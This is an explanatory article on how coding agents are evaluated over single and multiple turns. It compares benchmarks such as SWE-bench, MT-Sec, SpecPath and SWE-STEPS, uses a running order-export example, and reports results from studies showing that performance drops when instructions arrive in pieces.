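# Multi-turn and single-turn evaluation of coding agents: what changes when later instructions depend on earlier outputs

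## In what ways can a series of coding instructions be given to an agent?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it open and edit files, run commands, read the output and continue working. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that any score for an agent measures the harness and the model working together.

Developers usually make several requests. They ask for a component, try it out, ask for an extension, report a bug and change their minds. Yet most benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, give the agent a single request and grade the result (single-turn evaluation). Multi-turn evaluation gives the agent a series of requests. The same series can produce different scores, and sometimes a different ranking of agents, depending on whose code the agent starts from, how much of the earlier conversation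 it can read and how much it is told about later requests.

Suppose a shop's order system has a command that lists orders on the screen. In round 1, a developer asks an agent for a second command that exports the orders to a CSV file (a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open). In round 2, the developer asks for a date filter, so that an export can cover only March, for example. In round 3, the developer reports that the filter drops orders from the last day, and asks for a fix and a change of date format from 31/03/2026 to 2026-03-31. The bug is a common one. The program uses midnight at the start of 31 March as the cutoff, so it leaves out an order placed at 14:20 that day.

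### How tests grade the work

A test is a small program that runs the agent's code and compares the result with the expected one. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a form of test-based grading that many later benchmarks have kept. They collected bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, along with the code change that human developers made to resolve each one, and ran the project's tests before and after that change. Tests that went from failing to passing (fail-to-pass tests) show whether an agent has done what the request asked for, and every task has at least one. Tests that passed both times (pass-to-pass tests) show whether the agent has broken something that used to work, and there is a median of 51 of these per task. The agent gets credit for a task only if all the tests of both kinds pass.

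For round 1 of the order example, a fail-to-pass test would run the new export and check that it has one row per order, and a pass-to-pass test would check that the old listing still works. In a series, the tests change roles. The export test starts out as fail-to-pass, but from round 2 onwards it checks that the agent hasn't broken the export. Part of it becomes obsolete in round 3, when the developer no longer wants the old date format. A series therefore needs cumulative tests, which check the newest requirement and every earlier one still in force, and somebody has to track which requirements still apply. A regression occurs when a later edit breaks behaviour that worked after an earlier round.

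Tests check the code itself, so if an agent reports that the export works, the grader still runs the export. But tests can miss errors. If the tests for round 2 only use orders from the middle of the month, the faulty filter passes, and the error stays in the code until a later round exposes it. Tests can also fail correct code. In 2024, annotators vetting SWE-bench for OpenAI flagged 61.1% of the tasks they sampled because the tests might reject valid solutions. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) cite this figure in *Multi-step SWE* and warn that such mismatches compound over a long task, since every new request adds requirements.

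### Rounds and steps

A round, or turn, is one user instruction and all the work the agent does before it returns control to the user. A step is a single tool call within that work, such as opening a file or running a command. Round 1 of the order example might take ten steps or two hundred.

The literature uses "turn" and "step" inconsistently. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "multi-turn" only for exchanges between user and agent, excluding the agent's internal tool use. Zeng and colleagues use "step" for a complete engineering request with its own instruction, its own tests and a time budget of two to four hours, so their step is a round. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each exchange between the agent and its model as a turn, and so reports averages of roughly 200 to 1,150 turns for tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. An agent can make five hundred tool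 calls on one instruction without having to handle a second.

The earliest of these tests gave the model one instruction per problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems in which a model completes one function and unit tests check it. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) built what they believed to be the first multi-turn benchmark for program writing: 115 problems, each split into at least three prompts, with the model writing a fragment of code for each prompt. Their largest Python model passed 47.34% when the prompts came one at a time and 38.74% when they were joined into one. The model had no tools or files, so its earlier code was only text it could read. *MINT*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), allowed up to five turns on each of 586 problems, 136 of them in coding. In each turn the model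 either gave code to run or proposed an answer, and the problem never changed. Even so, the number of turns could change how models ranked. With one turn, claude-instant-1 trailed claude-2 (12.1% against 26.4%), but with five it led (45.9% against 39.9%). SWE-bench, from the same year, returned to single instructions but set them in whole projects averaging 438,000 lines, and the best model resolved 1.96% of its 2,294 tasks. Scores on this kind of benchmark have since risen steeply. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, citing growing contamination (the tasks appearing in models' training data). On SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it recommended, pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, by OpenAI's count. Most benchmarks in which an agent keeps building on its own code date from 2026.

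### Four designs in one notation

Sobal and colleagues describe an agent as a function that takes its current state and a text description and returns a new state. For comparing designs it helps to split the state in two. The workspace $W$ consists of the files, dependencies and running environment that the agent edits. The transcript $H$ consists of the earlier instructions, replies and tool outputs that the model can still read. ("Still", because harnesses compress a transcript once it outgrows the model's limit. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for the complete record of a trial.) If $A$ is the agent and $x_k$ the instruction of round $k$, then

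$$(W_k, H_k) = A(x_k, W_{k-1}, H_{k-1}),$$

where $W_0$ is the code at the outset and $H_0 = \varnothing$, an empty transcript. Two more symbols cover code that the agent did not write. $W^*_k$ is the workspace after a reference solution, which the benchmark's authors have prepared and checked, has completed the first $k$ rounds. $V_k$ is the human-written code that comes with a separate task. Each design then amounts to a choice of what goes into the brackets.

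| Design | What the agent receives | Resets | Carries over | Reveals in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated task | $A(x_k, V_k, \varnothing)$ | Workspace and transcript, before every task | Nothing | Nothing beyond the one instruction |
| Concatenated prompt | $A(x_1 + \dots + x_n, W_0, \varnothing)$ | Nothing, as there is only one round | The agent's own code and transcript, within that round | All the instructions |
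| Reference-state test | $A(x_k, W^*_{k-1}, H)$, with $H$ chosen by the designer | The agent's earlier code, in favour of the reference code | At most the earlier instructions | Nothing beyond round $k$ |
| Dependent chain | $A(x_k, W_{k-1}, H_{k-1})$ | Nothing | The agent's own code and transcript | Nothing beyond round $k$ |

The three order requests can be given as three isolated tasks. For the date filter, the agent receives a system in which a human has already written a correct export, and the instruction has to state what the filter should apply to. Fully correct code would leave nothing to fix in Round 3, so the designer has to start from a snapshot in which a human's filter drops the last day, and the agent repairs someone else's mistake. SWE-bench handles real bug reports in the same way. The advantage of this design is that a failure on one task cannot affect the next, but that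 is also its weakness for anyone studying a series of requests. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses it as the baseline against which it compares chains of changes.

A concatenated prompt puts the whole series into one message. Joined word for word, the order requests would make little sense, because the agent would read a complaint about a filter that nobody has written yet. A careful designer would instead merge them into a final specification for an export that writes dates as 2026-03-31 and has a filter that includes the whole of the last day. But then the agent learns about the problem with the last day before it writes any code, and it never has to change a date format it has already used. How much the merged specification reveals early depends on the series. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*,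 run the same 61 tasks both with all requirements upfront and with requirements arriving one after another. They label 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements as depending on new information from the user, or on a discovery, that was not available earlier in the interaction, whereas an agent given the full specification has all of it from the start.

In a reference-state test, the designer picks one round and uses the reference solution for all earlier rounds. For round 2, the agent starts with a working export and only has to add the filter. This resembles an isolated task and can start from identical code, but the instruction is still worded as a follow-up, cumulative tests also cover the earlier rounds, and the same round also occurs in a dependent chain, so the two results can be compared. Because the agent did none of the earlier work, it has no genuine transcript of it, and the designer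 can supply either the earlier instructions or nothing. Round 3 raises the same problem as before. If the reference filter is correct, the designer must either plant the fault or keep only the request for a new date format.

The dependent chain is the only one of these designs in which the agent returns to code it wrote earlier with a new instruction. Suppose that in round 1 the agent converted each date to text as soon as it read the order from the database. The filter in round 2 then has to compare strings such as "31/03/2026", which do not sort in date order. If the agent had kept the dates as date values until it wrote the file, the filter would be a small addition. Both versions pass every test of round 1. An isolated task or a reference-state test would never show the difference, because in both of them someone else decided how to store the dates.

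Chains also differ in how much they carry over between rounds. Feng and colleagues keep both the workspace and the conversation. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a chain that keeps the agent's files but starts every round in a fresh session with no dialogue history, written $A(x_k, W_{k-1}, \varnothing)$. Chains also differ in what happens after a failed round. In the fresh-session chain, the next round starts from whatever the agent left behind, and Zeng and colleagues likewise grade every round even if an earlier one scored zero. Sobal and colleagues end the series at the first failure that the agent does not repair within its allowed retries.

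### Three kinds of dependence

A later instruction can depend on an earlier round in at least three senses, and a benchmark may contain one without the others.

The weakest kind of dependence is on earlier text. "Add a date filter" is incomplete unless the agent knows it refers to the CSV export. The agent needs the transcript, or just the earlier instructions, and a designer can remove the dependence by rewriting the sentence so that it stands alone. The agent can often also work out the meaning from the files, since a search of the code will find a recent export command.

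Dependence on earlier code is harder to remove. An agent cannot filter an export that does not exist, however the instruction is worded. Zeng and colleagues choose series with this kind of dependence. In one, which follows the releases of a database engine, the agent adds indexes only after it has built the storage layers they rest on. The designer decides whether the earlier code is the agent's own or comes from a reference solution. Feng and colleagues represent these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from one group of requirements to another that needs it, and order the groups so that each comes after the ones it needs. The fresh-session chain shows that instructions can depend on earlier code without sharing a transcript. The CodeGen benchmark had both, with the earlier code inside the transcript.

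The remaining kind of dependence is on what the agent actually did. In round 3, the new date format is a change of requirements that the developer could have written down weeks before, while the complaint about the last day reports something the developer observed. Feng and colleagues call the first kind evolution feedback, which adds or clarifies requirements, and the second completion feedback, which reports that the software fails a requirement the user has already stated. MINT's simplest simulated user gives almost only completion feedback, replying after a wrong first attempt that the answer is wrong. In work on an evolving codebase, only a dependent chain allows such feedback, and even then a person or program has to look at the agent's work before deciding what to send.

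In many chains, every instruction is written in advance and worded so that it holds for any workspace. In a series on the programming language Lua, for example, Zeng and colleagues tell the agent that the workspace holds a Lua implementation in Java and ask for version 5.4 in place of the release it implements now. Messages from real conversations are harder to reuse because they often respond to what a particular agent did. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 recorded sessions between developers and agents into tasks, and concluded that they could not replay the developers' later messages verbatim to a different agent. In the order example, the user's message says that the filter drops orders from the last day. If the new agent got the filter right in round 2, that message is false, and an agent that believes it may well break the filter by pushing the end date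 one day too far. Wu, Zhao and colleagues instead have a language model play the user and raise a point only when the new agent's work calls for it.

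## If the information is the same, does giving it over several turns change the result?

The developer who asks for an export, then a date filter, then a new date format could have put most of this in one message. An agent may do worse when the requests arrive separately, even if the developer planned them all in advance and none of them refers to the agent's work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of splitting up the information alone. They cut instructions from single-turn benchmarks into pieces and gave the same models the same information either all at once or one piece at a time. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models answered in a chat without tools or files, so there was no workspace $W$ and only the transcript $H$ carried over between turns.

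### Shards and the five conditions

Laban and colleagues call each piece a shard. The first shard states the overall aim, and each later one adds a detail. For example, one HumanEval problem is to write a function that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever drops below zero. In the sharded version, the user first asks for a function that finds out whether an account is ever negative. Over the next turns, the user specifies the input type (a list of integers), the starting balance (0), and what the function should return.

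A language model proposed the shards, and two authors reviewed every set by hand. The shards had to preserve all the information in the original instruction, and the shards after the first had to make sense in any order. To check this, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with the shards joined and ten times with the shards joined in random order. They discarded an instruction if either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score.

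A second language model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user. It has all the shards and picks the one that best fits the exchange so far, for example by answering a question the tested model has just asked. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The system grades each complete answer the model offers and counts the best one, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The model therefore gets several tries in the sharded version and only one in the single-turn version, which should, if anything, favour the sharded version.

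The experiments use five conditions. FULL gives the original instruction in one message. CONCAT gives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. SHARDED reveals the shards turn by turn. RECAP adds a final turn to SHARDED that restates every shard, and SNOWBALL repeats all the earlier shards each time it reveals a new one. The main experiment used the first three conditions, with 15 models and about 100 instructions for each of six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software interfaces, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. Ten runs of each combination produced more than 200,000 conversations.

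### Why CONCAT matters

Two things change between FULL and SHARDED. The information arrives later, and its wording is different. Shards are more casual than the original instructions, and rewriting could lose a detail that the tests check. CONCAT has the wording of the shards but gives everything at once, so the gap between FULL and CONCAT measures the rewording and the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED measures the timing. (The simulated user rewords the shards lightly once more, which CONCAT doesn't cover.)

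Across all models and tasks, CONCAT averaged 95.1% of FULL. The instructions that stayed in the experiment therefore lost little in the rewording, and most of the 39% drop comes from giving the information over several turns. The 80% filter helped produce the 95.1% average, so the result doesn't show that any instruction could be split with so little loss.

On the code task the picture is a bit different:

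| Score on Python functions | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The average model scores about 21 points lower in SHARDED than in FULL, but 6.5 of those points are already lost in CONCAT, where the instructions are reworded as bullet points but still given in one turn. Llama 3.3 70B loses 20 points, nearly all of them because of the rewording, so comparing only FULL and SHARDED would wrongly attribute its drop to the long conversation. From CONCAT to SHARDED, the average score on code drops by 23%. Scores fell much more on other tasks. GPT-4.1 fell from 86.5 to 46.0 on database queries,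 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.1 to 36.3 on API calls.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks at all, or that it solves the same tasks less often. Laban and colleagues separate the two with percentiles. If $S = \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}$ are the scores (0 to 100) from $N$ runs of one instruction, with $N = 10$ here, then

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A^{90} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U^{90}_{10} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

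$\bar{P}$ is the average performance. Aptitude, $A^{90}$, is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability, $U^{90}_{10}$, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% from FULL to SHARDED. For a fixed instruction, the best and worst sharded runs were about 50 points apart.

The conclusion that models mainly become unreliable depends partly on how these measures work. Four of the six tasks, including code, are pass/fail, so every score is 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it has the full instruction and in five of ten when it gets the instruction in shards. Its average halves, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. Even three passes in ten would give an aptitude of 100. So on pass/fail tasks, nearly any loss short of total failure on a problem shows up as unreliability.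 The results do show that the models could still solve most of the sharded problems some of the time. Laban and colleagues accordingly advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong and put all the requirements in a single message.

Laban and colleagues lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 1 to 0. GPT-4o's unreliability dropped from 17.8 to 2.8 in FULL but remained around 30 in SHARDED, even when the simulated user was also at 0. A model's output can still vary between runs at temperature 0, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

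### What goes wrong in the conversation

The models often answered too early. On the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so this is a correlation, and early answers may be more common on some kinds of problems. But the earliest group did worse than the latest for all 15 models. Correct programs were also longer in SHARDED (850 characters against 668 in FULL), as one would expect if models patch an earlier attempt when they should start again.

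Splitting the information across turns doesn't seem to be enough on its own to cause the drop. Laban and colleagues added a seventh task, translating a German document that arrives two sentences at a time, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when given the whole document at once. The models could translate each new pair of sentences without revising their earlier work, whereas in the code task a new piece of the instructions can invalidate the whole function.

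When a task requires revision, splitting the instruction over just two turns makes the model less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and the same two models, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Laban and colleagues add that they chose only instructions that could be cut into eight shards. These are more complex than the usual ones, which have three to five shards, so reliability may fall less when a simpler instruction is split in two.

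Repeating what the user had said recovers only part of the lost score, which suggests that the models are not merely forgetting it. On the four pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 in CONCAT and 59.1 in SHARDED, which rose to 65.3 with SNOWBALL and 76.6 with RECAP. GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.4 in CONCAT and 50.4 in SHARDED, which rose to 61.8 and 66.5. The RECAP result is the stronger evidence, because in the last turn the model gets every requirement in one message, as in CONCAT, and is also told that its earlier answers were wrong. A correct earlier answer would also have earned the point, so if GPT-4o had done as well in the last turn as in CONCAT, it would have scored at least 90.9. It scored 14 points lower. The main difference from CONCAT is that in the last turn the model also has a transcript of its own failed attempts.

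A warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the first message) gave mixed results. Laban and colleagues added one sentence saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask for clarification. GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose by only one point. Its code score rose from 61.3 to 68.0, closing nearly a third of the gap to CONCAT, but its score on calls to software interfaces fell by 6 points. These are single comparisons with one model, but they suggest that the size of the drop on code depends on the prompt.

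### MT-Sec: the same goal by a longer route

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) made a related comparison for code alone and included agents. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, starts from 792 single-turn programming tasks, each with tests for correct behaviour and for a security weakness, such as letting an attacker run commands. GPT-4o wrote three different three-turn conversations for each task, 2,376 in all. Three security experts reviewed the conversations, and the authors rewrote those that failed.

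The conversations come in three types. In expansion, the user asks for partial functionality and then extends it. In one task, to reach a function that runs any system command with any arguments, the user first asks for a version without arguments and then for one with a single argument. In editing, the user first asks for a fixed command and later changes their mind. In refactoring, the user specifies the function in the first turn and then asks for a tidier structure. All three end at the original task's goal, so the original tests can grade the final code. The information isn't strictly the same as in the single prompt, because the intermediate requests are new and, in editing, the user later withdraws some of them.

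Rawal and colleagues tested 32 models. They also tested GPT-5 inside three coding agents (Aider, Codex and OpenHands). The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the code was both correct and secure.

| | One prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
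| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |

Averaged over the three types, Claude Opus 4 scores 40.0, 23% below its single-prompt result. The order of the types by size of drop fits what Laban and colleagues found. The drop is smallest in refactoring, where the model has the specification from the start, and some small models improve there. Agents' scores drop more than those of the model alone, even though agents can edit files and run code.

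Rawal and colleagues ran two controls on a subset of the tasks. The first tests whether a longer transcript alone causes the drop. They replaced the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks and kept only the last turn as the target. o4-mini scored 56.8 with one prompt, 58 after two irrelevant turns and 38.7 in expansion. Most of the six models behaved similarly, although the small Qwen3 8B lost about 6 points to the irrelevant turns, half of what it lost in expansion. For the stronger models, length doesn't explain the drop when the instructions total a few hundred words.

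The second control, which corresponds to CONCAT, joins the three turns into one prompt with instructions to carry out the requests in order. o4-mini scored 51.8 this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49.6, each 3 to 5 points below its score on the original single prompt. The models lost 15 to 18 points in expansion, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of that loss comes from the longer specification, and the rest appears only when the turns are separate.

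### Does the grading add to the drop?

The way Rawal and colleagues test code complicates that last figure. They test only the code that exists after the third turn, and in expansion tasks they first join the code from all three replies. They do this because a model may write only the new part in its last reply, and that part would fail without the earlier ones, but joining the replies can also break correct code.

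Suppose the third reply contains a complete, correct program. In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name, so the joined file will usually behave like the last reply. But if the first reply ends with an example call that crashes, the file stops before it reaches the correct code. MT-Sec also has tasks in Go and Rust, whose compilers reject a file that defines the same function twice. If Rawal and colleagues applied the rule literally in those languages, a model would fail for rewriting its full program in each reply.

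Their second control can't rule this out. A joined prompt gets a single reply, with nothing to join, so the comparison between 51.8 and 38.7 changes both the number of turns and the way the code is put together. The rule probably doesn't explain most of the drop, though. Editing tasks don't use it, and the two best models still lose 10 to 11 points there. The agents work directly on files, so they presumably don't need it, and they lose 21 to 27 points in expansion, although they also have other problems, such as failed tool calls and writing to the wrong file. The editing figures are the safer estimate of how much separate turns lower the score. Rescoring the expansion tasks on the last reply alone, wherever it is a complete program, would show how much the rule adds to the drop.

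The harness can also cause this kind of drop. Aider can have a model either submit search-and-replace blocks or rewrite the whole file. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.4 with blocks and 53.9 with whole files. In expansion, it scored 7.0 with blocks and 31.7 with whole files. The model often used up its allowed attempts without producing an edit that Aider could apply, and this mattered far more once there was existing code to edit.

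Many of the failures were also easy to fix with the right information. When Rawal and colleagues gave Aider with o3 the benchmark's own tests and up to three retries, the share of correct and secure solutions rose from 37.8% to 92.7% in expansion and from 67.2% to 98.9% with one prompt. The gap between the two settings shrank from 29 points to 6. Ordinary users don't have a hidden test suite to provide, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what feedback can do.

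### Does the drop persist in newer models?

The newest models in Laban and colleagues' main experiment date from April 2025, and the newest in MT-Sec is GPT-5, from August 2025. Several groups have since repeated or adapted the sharding experiment.

Laban's team reran the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python task. The improvement on code is probably smaller than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 14% between CONCAT and SHARDED in the original experiment.

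Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 627 sharded instructions from the same six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, scores were lower in SHARDED than in FULL by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with the full instruction but did not have the smallest drop, so single-turn scores alone would not have shown which model lost the least. On code and maths, the size of the drop depended heavily on the model.

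GPT-4o was tested in both studies. Its gap over the six tasks works out at 28 points in the original experiment and 19 here. Li and colleagues used temperature 0 and graded only the final answer, though grading only the final answer should, if anything, have widened the gap. Whatever the cause, the same model's gap can differ by 9 points between two versions of the same experiment, so Luna's 13.7 should be compared with GPT-4o's 19.3 from the same study. Luna's gap is a bit under a third smaller than that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but would look about half the size if compared with the original 28.

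Studies of other tasks and of possible remedies also find that models do worse over several turns. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), ten models answering factual questions from memory lost 17%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the performance of a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 still dropped severely, but models did better when another component first rewrote the conversation as one explicit instruction. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% in models not trained on the problem, and training on it recovered 75 to 100% of the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED. If training can remove most of the drop, the drop probably reflects how current models behave more than a limit on what they can do, and benchmark results on it could go out of date quickly.

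*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) is the closest of these studies to real coding agents. It includes tasks from SWE-bench and tests GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, among others. Its users reveal details late, revise them or switch to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% on most tasks, and by more on SWE-bench. Several agents, including GPT 5.1, timed out after using up their limit of 100 tool calls, even though the limit reset each turn and gave them more calls in total. These results are hard to compare with the sharding results because a user who revises a request is no longer giving the same information, and an agent that runs out of tool calls fails whether or not it understood the request.

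### Fixed instructions and the model's own output

Laban and colleagues and Rawal and colleagues both fixed the content of their instructions before any model wrote code. The simulated user in SHARDED chooses which shard to reveal next based on the model's replies, but the shards cannot refer to the model's code because they have to make sense in any order. In MT-Sec, the third instruction is a request for the same function regardless of what the first two replies contained. Only the last turn of RECAP is a response to the model's work, and it adds only that the earlier answers were wrong.

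A model in these experiments could therefore ignore everything it had written, reread the user's messages and write the final program from scratch, because the right answer didn't depend on its earlier code. So the results show how much splitting an instruction lowers performance, including any effect of the model's own drafts distracting it, but not what happens when later work has to build on earlier work.

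Models seem to rely on their earlier code even when they don't have to. Li and colleagues took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The overall average score rose slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, and scores on calls to software interfaces rose by 22 points. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise reports a partial recovery on school maths when the model's past replies are left out. On code, however, scores in Li and colleagues' experiment fell by 13 points, and four of the five models did worse, so their earlier drafts were apparently useful overall. Some of that loss may come from the method, because the simulated user had worded its messages to fit the original replies, and its answers to the model's questions are hard to follow without those questions.

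## What is lost when dependent instructions are joined into one prompt?

Joining a series of instructions into one prompt can change the task when later instructions depend on earlier work, so an agent's score on the joined prompt may not be the best it could do on the series. The joined version is easier to run because the agent works once and the tests run once. Models also did better in the chat experiments when everything was in one message, but the right answer in those experiments never depended on the model's earlier code.

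### What happens to the order export

The first two order requests join well. "Add a command that exports orders to a CSV file, with an optional date filter" describes the same software as the two separate messages. Both requirements still apply at the end, neither refers to anything the agent did, and the same tests can grade the final code.

When the rounds are joined into one prompt, the complaint in round 3 can only be included as an advance warning about the last day. The agent then no longer has to find a fault in its own code from a user's description and fix it without breaking the export. Shen and colleagues report that weaker agents tend to miss early requirements, while the best agents more often fail on corrections and regressions. Joining may therefore remove the rounds that are hardest for the best agents.

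An instruction to fix a bug still makes sense in a joined prompt if the bug was in the code before the series began. For example, one joined document in the benchmark of Shastry and colleagues is for DVC, a data versioning tool. It combines a new command for importing from databases with a fix for a function that reads the wrong environment variable, and that function is already in the starting code $W_0$.

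The change of date format can be joined, but the joined prompt includes only the final format, so the agent never has to find and convert all the code that reads or writes the old one without disturbing anything else. The series that Zeng and colleagues take from real software contain larger changes of this kind. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate integer type, so 10/2, which used to print as 5, now prints as 5.0. An agent that has built a Lua 5.2 interpreter must change how the interpreter represents numbers while keeping the rest of the language working. An agent asked for Lua 5.5 from the outset builds the newer number system directly and never has to make that change.

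Joining the prompts can also hide a poor design, because the agent sees the later instructions before it starts. The agent in the earlier example converts each date to text as soon as it reads the order. In the chain, this shortcut complicates the filter in round 2, and the new format in round 3 may then break the filter. In the joined prompt, the agent knows the final format from the start and converts dates to text like "2026-03-31". Text in that format sorts in date order, unlike "31/03/2026", so the same shortcut causes far less trouble.

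Finally, a joined prompt has no intermediate versions to check. In the chain, the shop could start using the export after round 1, and the tests show whether it works by then. In the joined version, the export can be broken for most of the session and still pass if it works at the end. Zeng and colleagues count a series as solved only if every round passes its own tests, and testing only the final code can't reproduce that measure.

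### When are the two forms equivalent?

A joined prompt and a chain can be equivalent in the sense that they ask for the same final software. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, define this sense formally. With slightly different letters, let $R_k$ be the set of requirements in force after round $k$, $N_k$ the requirements that the round adds and $D_k$ those that it withdraws. Then

$$R_k = (R_{k-1} \setminus D_k) \cup N_k,$$

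and two series are equivalent if they end with the same set $R_n$. A request for a new date format withdraws one requirement and adds another. If the complaint in round 3 only restates what the filter should have done anyway, the three order messages and the merged specification are equivalent in this sense.

For the two forms to set the same work as well, four further conditions have to hold:

- The designer could have written every instruction before the agent started.
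- No round withdraws or replaces an earlier requirement, so $D_k = \varnothing$ for every $k$.
- Knowing the later instructions would not change how the agent carries out the earlier ones.
- The same tests grade only the final code, and the agent gets the same budget and the same feedback in both forms.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Unrelated changes, such as the CSV export and a new heading for the on-screen list, meet it. Even the first two order requests don't quite meet it, because an agent that knows a date filter is coming has a reason to keep dates as date values.

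*SpecPath* tests how much the wording of a series of instructions matters when the agent reads the whole series before writing any code. It presents each of five changes from public Python projects as one direct request and as four equivalent histories. One history repeats the request, another spreads it over several turns, a third asks for an old behaviour and then replaces it, and the fourth adds a temporary requirement and then cancels it. Seven models, each in two harnesses, passed 78.8% of the time on the direct requests and 78.7% on average across the four histories. They passed 81.1% of the time on the history with the replaced behaviour, so reading a request that was later replaced did no visible harm on average, although five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

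Wu and colleagues put more weight on the 100 cases in which an agent passed the direct version and had valid results for all four histories. In 35 of these, the agent failed at least one history. An agent that fails one run in ten at random would fail at least one of four further runs 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$). Simply repeating the request also produced the most failures (19), more than replacing or cancelling a requirement. The 35 cases may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning the direct request four times would have shown how much variation to expect.

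If agents can usually work out which requirements still apply, the hard part of handling a replaced requirement is probably changing code that already implements the old one. *SpecPath* omits this step by design, and a joined prompt also omits it.

### SWE-STEPS: the same changes in three forms

SWE-STEPS, the benchmark of Shastry and colleagues, compares a joined document with a conversation on real projects. It has 168 tasks built from 963 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in six Python projects. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests from the same period of a project's history. For every pull request, the agent receives a description of the change and the names and signatures of the functions and classes involved. The same pull requests run in three settings:

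- In the isolated setting, the agent starts each pull request from correct human-written code.
- In the conversational setting, the pull requests arrive in order, the agent keeps its workspace and transcript, and tests from earlier pull requests still apply. This is a dependent chain.
- In the joined setting, the agent gets all the descriptions at once as a product requirements document.

The most capable models ran only on the Mini set, which has 15 tasks and 80 pull requests, with OpenHands as the agent. OpenHands works in cycles of up to 40 iterations. It is not allowed to run tests itself, but the harness runs them after each cycle and returns the error messages. The isolated and conversational settings allow three cycles per pull request. The joined setting allows the same total but shares it across the chain, so the agent gets 15 cycles for a chain of five pull requests and can divide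 them freely.

| Pull requests passed, of 80 | Isolated | Conversation | Joined document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | 30 |

All five models did best on isolated pull requests. Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tests overstate what agents can do by as much as 20 percentage points. That conclusion fits single pull requests better than whole chains. In 75 attempts at a chain across the five models, agents passed every pull request 8 times in the isolated setting, 9 times in the conversation and 5 times with the joined document.

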